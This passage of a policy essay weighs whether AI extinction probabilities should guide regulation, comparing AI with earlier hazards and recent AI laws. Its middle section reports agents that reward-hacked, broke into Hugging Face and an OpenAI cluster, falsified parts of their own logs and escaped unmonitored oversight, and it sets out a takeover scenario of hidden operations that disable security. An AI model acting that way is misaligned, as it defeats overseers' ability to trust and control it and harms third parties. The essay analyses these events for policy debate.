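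The advisory board published its recommendations in May 2016. It had commented on the design of Gryphon's study and used the results, but it didn't propose a maximum acceptable probability. It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review, and that the government should end the pause once it had a system for reviewing those projects.

### Review rules without a number

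NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework along the lines the board had suggested. Under the framework's main test, quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a project needed special review if it was expected to create an enhanced form of a germ that was "likely highly transmissible", likely to spread uncontrollably among people, and likely to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers also had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether there was a safer way to answer the same question.

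The framework therefore relied on probability without using numbers. Unlike the IPCC, the health department did not tie "likely" to a numerical range, so reviewers had to decide what it meant. The dispute had mainly been about the chance of the virus escaping, but "likely" described only what the virus would be like if it did. The department later cleared flu projects in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

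In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that covered more germs and every federal agency that paid for such research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the 2024 policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

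Officials took more than fourteen months to issue the policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, making it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The first also covers mirror organisms, so the government no longer funds making them. If a project only might have such results, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it.

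This ban is much broader than the 2014 pause, covering any biological agent and having no planned end. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the test still doesn't specify a probability, so one reviewer could take "substantial risk" to mean 1% and another 30%. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions could stop work needed to prepare for outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

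Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, although Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) gives the period as 120 days. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025 stays in force until the guidance and the new review system are ready.

### How far the pause tests the argument

Like NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, the pause limited only what the government would pay for, so it is a weak counterexample to claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability. The 2026 policy comes closer to a restriction, since universities that take federal money must also look for and report dangerous work that others fund, but it does not forbid private research. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation, which would be a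 proper test of claim B.

The first step of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was justified, because it was an ordinary induction from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. There was no comparable record for an engineered virus starting a pandemic. The nearest precedent is the H1N1 flu that reappeared in 1977 after about twenty years, whose return many scientists attribute to a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that containment in 1977 was poor by modern standards. One disputed case is not enough to estimate how often an engineered virus would start a pandemic.

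The pause still seems reasonable given what people knew in 2014. Laboratory workers had caught dangerous germs, and flu had spread around the world from small beginnings, so the feared accident would have been a new combination of familiar events. The pause affected few projects and did not cover the surveillance and vaccine work with the clearest benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had also argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that such experiments are unethical if scientists can get the same benefits more safely. Applying that test doesn't require knowing whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, as long as a safer method would work as well.

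It is harder to say whether the pause should have lasted more than three years. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, far more often than even his critics expected a laboratory to cause one. If his research could have reduced the harm from natural pandemics by just 1%, that would have been equivalent to removing a 0.03% annual chance of one, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for the risk from a single laboratory. Nobody had a justified figure for the benefit either, but if the benefit is real, a long delay does harm.

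By analogy, the dispute supports claim A, that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy. Published estimates of the risk of a laboratory-made flu pandemic ranged over nearly nine orders of magnitude. They were plainly too far apart for officials to use in deciding whether to fund the research, and officials did not choose between them. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in 2022 differed by a factor of about eight, but this closer agreement does not make the AI figures better grounded.

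The calculations were still worth publishing because they showed which facts were missing. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to report infections by laboratory biosafety level and individual laboratories to disclose their accidents. Those records would be fairly cheap to collect and would help replace some of the guesses on both sides.

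## Whether AI risk lacks the causal mechanism that earlier hazards had

Fouchier and his critics disagreed about almost every number, but they agreed that a pandemic would begin with a worker catching the virus and passing it on. A sceptic about AI can accept everything the earlier cases show and still object that nobody can describe a similar sequence of events leading to extinction by AI. Chemists could test how chlorine destroys ozone, and physicists could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but AI specialists have no comparable process to examine.

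In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, counts biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as existential risks "that we really understand". But he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and says people fear it mainly because of science fiction.

Defenders of claim B could respond to this objection by amending the claim to say that restrictive policy needs either a justified probability or an accepted mechanism. The amended claim would allow the bans on private plutonium and CFC aerosols. It would still rule out restrictions meant to prevent extinction by AI, if AI extinction has no accepted mechanism.

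### What "accepted mechanism" could mean

Scientists may accept a causal mechanism by any of three standards. The strictest requires that somebody has demonstrated each step, in a laboratory or in the world. A weaker one requires a model that predicts the harm and has passed some tests. The weakest requires only that most specialists agree the harm could happen that way. A hazard can meet one of these standards and fail another. In 1976, for example, flu experts agreed that a pandemic was possible but had no model that could predict one.

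The table grades each hazard on what people knew when they made the main decisions about it.

| Hazard | Steps demonstrated | Model that predicted the harm | Agreement among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of a city by an atomic bomb, 1946 | All | Good | Strong |
| Arms race leading to nuclear war, 1945 to 1950 | A race, from 1949, but no war | None | Weak |
| Germs from the Moon, 1969 | Infection by germs from Earth only | None | Most thought it very unlikely |
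| Earth microbes spreading on Mars, 1976 | Survival in laboratory tests, but not growth on Mars | A formula with a guessed chance of growth | Weak |
| Harm from recombinant bacteria, 1976 | Exchange of genes between bacteria, but no harm to people | None before the guidelines | Weak |
| Swine flu pandemic, 1976 | Spread within one army camp | None | Strong that it was possible |
| Ozone loss from CFCs, 1978 | Most, but no measured fall in ozone | Fair, with a wide range | Fairly strong |
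| Harm from greenhouse warming, 1992 | Absorption of heat, but not the cause of the warming so far | Fair for temperature, poor for damage | Strong on warming, weak on damage |
| Strangelets or black holes from colliders, 1999 to 2008 | None | Accepted physics predicted no harm | Strong that it would not happen |
| Pandemic from an engineered flu virus, 2014 | Laboratory infections and flu pandemics, but no undisputed case of one causing the other | Models that disagreed enormously | Weak |

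Only the atomic bomb scores well in every column, while recombinant DNA and the arms race score poorly. The National Institutes of Health had no relevant knowledge of half the steps by which a modified bacterium might hurt someone. The arms race depended on what governments would choose to do, which no experiment could show. Lacking an accepted mechanism would therefore not set AI apart from earlier hazards in general.

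The table supports Tokson less than that suggests, though. Where the mechanism was weakest, governments mostly relied on voluntary restraint or conditions on grants, or adopted policies that informed people still call mistakes. A defender of the amended rule could say that governments ought to behave this way. The Apollo quarantine, which had legal force, is the clearest exception, but it was brief and affected few people.

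The danger from AI, like the danger from the arms race, depends on behaviour that nobody can calculate from physical laws. But researchers can run an AI system thousands of times and record what it does, which nobody could do with the Soviet government.

### The four steps and the July 2026 attack

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four steps:

1. Companies build highly capable agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.
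2. The aims or conduct of some agents depart from their instructions.
3. Those agents can act beyond the limits that people have set for them.
4. They do harm that people cannot reverse.

Tokson's version went from building a superhuman AI to misalignment to extinction. Separating the third step from the fourth is useful because researchers now have direct evidence about the third.

Much of that evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI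 and took no payment from it, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

### Highly capable agents

Companies have a commercial reason to build more capable agents, and AI may speed up its own development. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI systems take over AI research. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when he made this case in lectures reprinted as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).

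In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later did so without any human telling them to. Wijk and colleagues think these agents, as a group, reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Tests of single agents may therefore understate what many agents can do together.

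Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view of this step. In their essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published on 14 September 2026, they concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

Being good at hacking is still far from being good at everything. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment published some months before the attack, found that AI systems were beginning to show some of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but not yet at the level required to do so. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the assessment describes the risk as unusually ambiguous.

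Developers now sound more worried than that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That is much sooner than 2100, but the forecast will still be hard to judge, because if nothing happens, Amodei can credit the safeguards and his critics can say the danger was never real.

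### Conduct that departs from instructions

The main theory behind the second step is reward hacking. Developers train agents by rewarding results they can measure. If an agent gets a high score by cheating and nobody notices, the training makes cheating more likely. According to Christiano, penalising the cheating developers catch sometimes produces agents that cheat more cleverly.

The July attack fits this theory well. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents responded by looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports that, in the investigation, an automated analysis classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as seeking the scoring program's code or information about it. Agents wrote in their reasoning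 that the user had not authorised the attack, but joined it anyway. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

The problem extends beyond one company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in a cybersecurity study that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab has a robust solution.

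Evidence also comes from outside cybersecurity. In a study summarised by MINT Research, Li and colleagues had thirteen models run competing vending businesses in 20 simulated year-long competitions, and told them only to run the business profitably. The researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails that the models sent as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements. More capable models were neither better nor worse overall, which counts against simply assuming that misaligned behaviour becomes more likely as capability increases. The classification was uncertain, however. When the researchers checked the reasoning behind 218 of the flagged emails, they could confirm a misaligned intention in only 33.

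Lying to a supplier might even count as following an instruction to make a profit. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls the idea of misalignment incoherent for a similar reason, since people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by cheating. That complaint about the word is fair, but it barely weakens the second step, which requires only that agents do things their operators have told them not to do.

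Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to commentary that describes the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. She sees no evidence that they felt anything, and blames reward hacking and OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had noticed months earlier. She is probably right, but the theory predicts reward hacking, and an agent can break into a computer without feeling anything.

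### Acting beyond authorised limits

An agent that is good at finding software flaws may find them in the software meant to contain it. It may also falsify the records people use to supervise it, and both of these things happened in July.

The agents got into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI disclosed that they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that break-in. In the same month, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests.

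Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, and no agent managed to rewrite an earlier part of its record. But the investigators had so much material that they relied on an AI model to read it, and that model was one of those involved in the attack. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

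Many of the attacking agents stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Neither happened because OpenAI had detected the attack. OpenAI later said that its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had not been running them on these tests.

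Critics therefore blame the people who set up the test. In *Going rogue*, Häggström quotes Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, who says humans had measured success by whether the system achieved an objective and had deliberately relaxed some of the usual controls. Breakthrough Journal argues more broadly that every prominent incident has involved models in tests designed to push their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

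These criticisms show that the agents got past weak defences, which is much less alarming than getting past strong ones. But the weak defences belonged to a leading AI company, and the victim was another company, which had no part in the test. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release.

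*On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They reached other organisations over the internet but kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Nobody has seen the fourth step, an AI takeover, happen. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems controlling events on Earth as humans do now, with any person who wanted to stop them as powerless as an individual opposing the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would regard the end of human self-government as terrible even if they survived. A takeover is therefore not the same as extinction, which would need another step.

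In a post that Platformer quotes, Cotra suggests that a takeover could begin with agents establishing a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, drawing later and more capable models into it, and disabling the security systems that might expose it. She thinks agents will probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months. She also says the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an estimate of how close the attack came to a takeover, not of how likely a takeover is, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that closeness.

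Christiano says the attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take control. Those are large differences. An agent pursuing a better test score may do a lot of damage, but it has no evident reason to continue once it has the score.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route than an AI takeover, in which damage to economic and political institutions accumulates until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Each kind of damage is more familiar than a takeover, but the final collapse is just as hypothetical.

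Researchers can at least examine some physical limits on extinction. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to rule out various ways AI might cause it. Breakthrough Journal reports that RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. RAND did not rule out deliberate overheating of the planet, if an AI could secretly produce enough of an extremely potent greenhouse gas. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. This is a good question, but RAND would be just as consistent if it accepted both scenarios as possible as if it rejected both.

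Researchers have demonstrated the first three steps in the table in limited forms, but not the fourth. They have no model that predicts the harm, and they disagree widely about how likely it is. Christiano accepts that there is no quantitative model or reference class for a takeover, and that any probability is a personal opinion. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

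AI risk in 2026 is therefore better supported than the danger from recombinant DNA was in 1976, when nobody had seen a modified organism do anything harmful. It is much less well supported than ozone loss was in 1978. The closest match is probably the engineered flu virus in 2014, although pandemics, the final stage of that feared accident, had happened many times before.

### Capability and power

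Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the July attack was serious but consider it primarily a security issue. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, they distinguish alignment, which means changing an AI system so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which means restricting and monitoring it from outside. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that extra spending would do more good on control than on alignment. Control methods will have to improve as agents do, so they don't consider control a solved problem.

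They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is dangerous in an unlimited number of ways. They want governments and companies to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

This fits the position they took in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a tool people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises their view as being that people and organisations will mostly keep control of AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of people's work.

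An AI system can be capable without having power. An agent that can break into a server does not own the building, pay for the electricity or command the people who maintain the machines. In July the attack faded once the agents stopped running. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to turn their abilities into power that people could not take back, and the evidence for the first three steps does not show that they could do this.

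Critics reply that people may give AI systems power because it is useful, and that agents can sometimes take more. Agents used their capabilities to obtain administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster, which was a form of power. Switching an agent off also requires somebody to notice what it is doing, and in July the people in charge did not stay attentive. The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it is reassuring only if the people in charge stay attentive.

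Narayanan and Kapoor also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. Cotra is less hopeful. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The evidence so far fits both views. The public learned most of the details because OpenAI chose to let investigators in, and we can't tell from a visible incident how many others went unseen.

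The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how mild the first incident was. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares this to a patient who hears that he has cancer and relaxes because his first symptom is a slight cough. The comparison answers Cowen's argument, but doctors know from many patients how cancer progresses. There is good evidence that AI capabilities keep growing, but none yet about whether the harm grows to the point of extinction.

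The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that matters most for claim B is about cyberattacks. They write that nobody can yet be certain whether AI will favour attackers over defenders, but that there is enough evidence to warrant urgent action. Without giving a probability, they call for companies to be liable for what their agents do and for standards on how AI companies govern themselves. In May, they had argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that restrictions based on anticipated harm need more justification than restrictions based on harm that has already occurred. Cyberattacks by agents have now caused harm, whereas extinction is still an anticipated harm.

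### Why more evidence may not settle the number

In early 2026 a critic of P(doom) offered a technical reason why estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary so much. He calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same whichever reasonable scientific framework people use. The probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if no asteroid that size has hit before, because everyone accepts the mechanism and each new observation of the orbit narrows the estimate. With AI, people disagree about which mechanism will determine the outcome. One framework predicts that training will produce deceptive systems that eventually take over, another predicts that institutions will keep such systems in check, and both may fit everything that has happened so far.

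The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one theory as under the other. If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the evidence gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Suppose one person initially gives the takeover theory a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. Evidence that is twice as likely under the takeover theory as under the other moves them to 67% and 2%. They would need evidence about a thousand times as likely under the takeover theory to reach 99.9% and 91%.

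The disagreement then carries over to the probability of catastrophe. If w is the weight someone gives to the theories that predict high risk, H is the risk under those theories and L is the risk under the others, then:

P(catastrophe) = w × H + (1 − w) × L

Two people can calculate correctly from the same history and get different estimates of the risk. If the risk is 50% under the high-risk theories and 1% under the low-risk theories, someone who gives the high-risk theories a weight of 0.9 gets about 45%, and someone who gives them 0.1 gets about 6%.

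New evidence can even increase disagreement. After the July attack, many safety researchers saw a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity specialists thought the company had neglected basic precautions.

The critic also argues that "permanent loss of humanity's potential", a common definition of existential catastrophe, is impossible to test. However bad things look at a given date, people might recover later, so any rule that judges a simulated future after a limited time will get some cases wrong. This objection is weaker, because forecasters can choose an unambiguous event instead. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, were asked about extinction by 2100.

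A reader raised a stronger objection to the main argument. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw a Moon-sized object heading straight for them, they could predict the result from physics without any past cases. The reader thought people could similarly learn a great deal about AI from what they already know about algorithms, economics and politics. The critic answered that the inhabitants know the mechanism, and that a large amount of evidence does not help unless the rival theories predict different things.

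That answer is right in principle, but the critic exaggerates how evenly the evidence supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework led them to expect that companies would take basic precautions, and they have admitted that this was wrong. The July attack is therefore useful evidence for choosing between theories about the second and third steps, but much weaker evidence for choosing between theories about the fourth, where most of the disagreement about extinction lies.

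A probability also need not stay non-canonical. Viking's tests of the Martian soil brought specialists much closer to agreement about whether Earth microbes could grow there. The same argument counts against confident low estimates of AI risk, since those depend just as much on the framework. If the argument is correct, it supports claim A but not claim B, because officials can act on the steps that researchers have demonstrated without agreeing on an overall probability.

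As a remedy, the critic proposes that opponents agree in advance on warning signs and on which way each one should move their estimates. His example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Russell Alexander's question about when to store the swine flu vaccine had the same purpose. Safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists had made no such agreement before July 2026, so each group could interpret the attack to fit what it already believed.

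## What earlier restrictions cost and what AI restrictions would cost

A government that takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously still has to consider what it would give up by acting. When American agencies banned CFC hair sprays in 1978, they still allowed CFCs in refrigerators, partly because they were harder to replace there. A sceptic can argue that AI would also be hard to replace. On this view, earlier precautions required little sacrifice, were narrow or were easy to undo, and limits on AI development would be none of these, so history justifies much less than Tokson thinks.

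### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish two approaches to catastrophic risk. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences to build models, or a ban on openly released ("open-weight") models. Resilience means acting before a disaster to make harm less likely or less severe when something goes wrong. They recommend resilience and tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

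Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures fall into four groups. Three consist of "no regret" policies, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report accidents, and building early warning systems. The fourth includes encouraging competition and open releases of models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

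Narayanan and Kapoor's list of policies includes releasing models that people can copy, which is one of the least reversible policies in the debate. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, whereas a government can end a pause whenever it likes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster. Anyone could download free automated tools that found flaws far better than an unaided person could, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. Against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous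 materials. These measures would also work against terrorists who never use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but it does impose some on others. A rule that DNA manufacturers must check their customers restricts firms that have done nothing wrong, to prevent an attack that has not happened. The rule is probably worth having, but only because its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that American governments have a poor record on resilience, which needs many agencies to cooperate. They call resilience far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation but give no figure for either.

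### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers would justify "extraordinary" regulations to keep some products off the market. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It acts on anticipated harm instead of harm that has already occurred.
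- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers or executive orders.

A policy can count as extraordinary without having all three marks. On this view, precaution is sometimes warranted, but each mark raises the standard of justification, as does the existence of a less restrictive alternative. This is a presumption against restrictive policy, whereas the strict version of claim B requires such policy to have a justified probability behind it. To weaken the presumption, critics need examples of past restrictions that had several of the marks and cost a lot, but were still justified on fairly thin evidence.

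The table applies the marks to the earlier policies that restricted somebody. It leaves out the swine flu programme, which was voluntary; the climate convention, which set no enforceable limits; and the sterilisation of spacecraft, which space agencies mostly imposed on themselves. "Substitutes" means other ways to get what the restriction took away.

| Policy | Anticipated harm? | Restricted people not responsible? | Bypassed normal lawmaking? | Cost | Substitutes | Reversibility |
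|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership of bomb material, 1946 | Yes, though Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do | Yes | No | Low, with almost no private industry | None | Congress loosened it in 1954 |
| Atomic secrecy, 1946 | Yes | Yes, including Britain | No | High for scientists and allies | None | Congress could relax it, but not recover lost cooperation |
| Apollo quarantine, 1969 | Yes | Partly, as the crews were possible carriers | Partly, as NASA issued the rule on launch day | Three weeks' isolation for each crew | Not needed, as the missions went ahead | NASA dropped it in 1971 |
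| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Yes | No | No, as they were conditions on grants | Moderate, mostly delay and new laboratories | Weakened bacteria and safer experiments | NIH relaxed them by 1982 |
| CFC aerosol ban, 1978 | Mostly | No | No | Between a $209 million loss and a $71 million gain a year | Pumps, roll-ons, other propellants | The FDA could withdraw it, but closed firms might not reopen |
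| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Yes | No | Partly, as officials acted alone on federal funding | 18 projects at first | Safer methods for some questions | Lifted in 2017 |

All six earlier restrictions were based mainly on anticipated harm, so the first mark hardly separates AI from earlier hazards. Whether a policy has the second mark, restricting someone other than the party responsible for the harm, depends on which AI danger it addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor had misuse in mind, where a company sells a general tool and a criminal does the damage. But no criminal was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents and set their tasks, so a rule about how it contains them would restrict the responsible party. By this test, policies against loss of control are less extraordinary than policies against misuse.

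The last three columns of the table help the sceptic more. Only atomic secrecy combined a high cost with a lack of substitutes, and it is also one of the hardest of the six restrictions to defend. Halting AI development would stop companies that, according to the politicians who want to halt it, are investing "hundreds of billions of dollars". None of the restrictions in the table affected investment on nearly that scale.

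### What AI laws require

A halt is only one kind of limit on AI, though, and the laws that governments have actually passed are much milder.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Legislators did not say how probable a risk must be to count as material.

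The California Legislature's stated reasons for *California SB 53* (2025) don't include a probability of disaster either. Its findings cite testimony and an expert report commissioned by the governor as reflecting advances in AI "that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The law even removes some possible burdens by overriding local rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

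A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the fight over the bill brought sceptics of catastrophic risk together. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, others thought the government was relying on premises they didn't share to exceed its authority.

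New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes California's SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, which has no such ban. From January 2027, the act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

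The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its drafters offered no probability of catastrophe to justify the duties. The Act's voluntary code of practice lets companies estimate the risk in words instead of numbers.

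President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not name a common auditor or agree on how to test models. The text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

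Trump had already signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. When the order was still a rumour, Narayanan and Kapoor placed it low on their scale and said it could give defenders more time to prepare if done well.

The exception to this mildness is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent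 AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

Here too the case rests on warnings and incidents rather than a number. In the announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity". He and Casar also cited AI systems that had hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated research. U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's March bill to stop the construction of new data centres, also put expert warnings first among its findings. One supporter of the ban did make a claim about probability. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the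 "most likely outcome" of the current path.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Could it stop a company from building or releasing a model? | Probability of catastrophe cited | Marks of an extraordinary intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Only if the Commission orders a withdrawal | None | Partly anticipated harm |
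| California's SB 53 | In force | No | None | Partly anticipated harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | None | Partly anticipated harm |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No | None | Made outside lawmaking, but forces nobody |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Yes, permanently in some cases | None from its sponsors | Mostly anticipated harm; some burden on people not responsible |

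Claim A, that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy, therefore doesn't directly rule out any of these measures, since nobody based them on such a probability. Claim B would rule out the ban. It would also rule out the disclosure laws if it applied to even minor legal requirements, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support mandatory transparency and incident reporting.

### Why the price decides whether the probability matters

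Suppose one official puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, and another puts it at 0.01%, or 800,000. Suppose also that a two-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year. Two million people would then die because of the delay. The first official expects the pause to save eight million lives and should support it, while the second expects it to save 80,000 and should oppose it.

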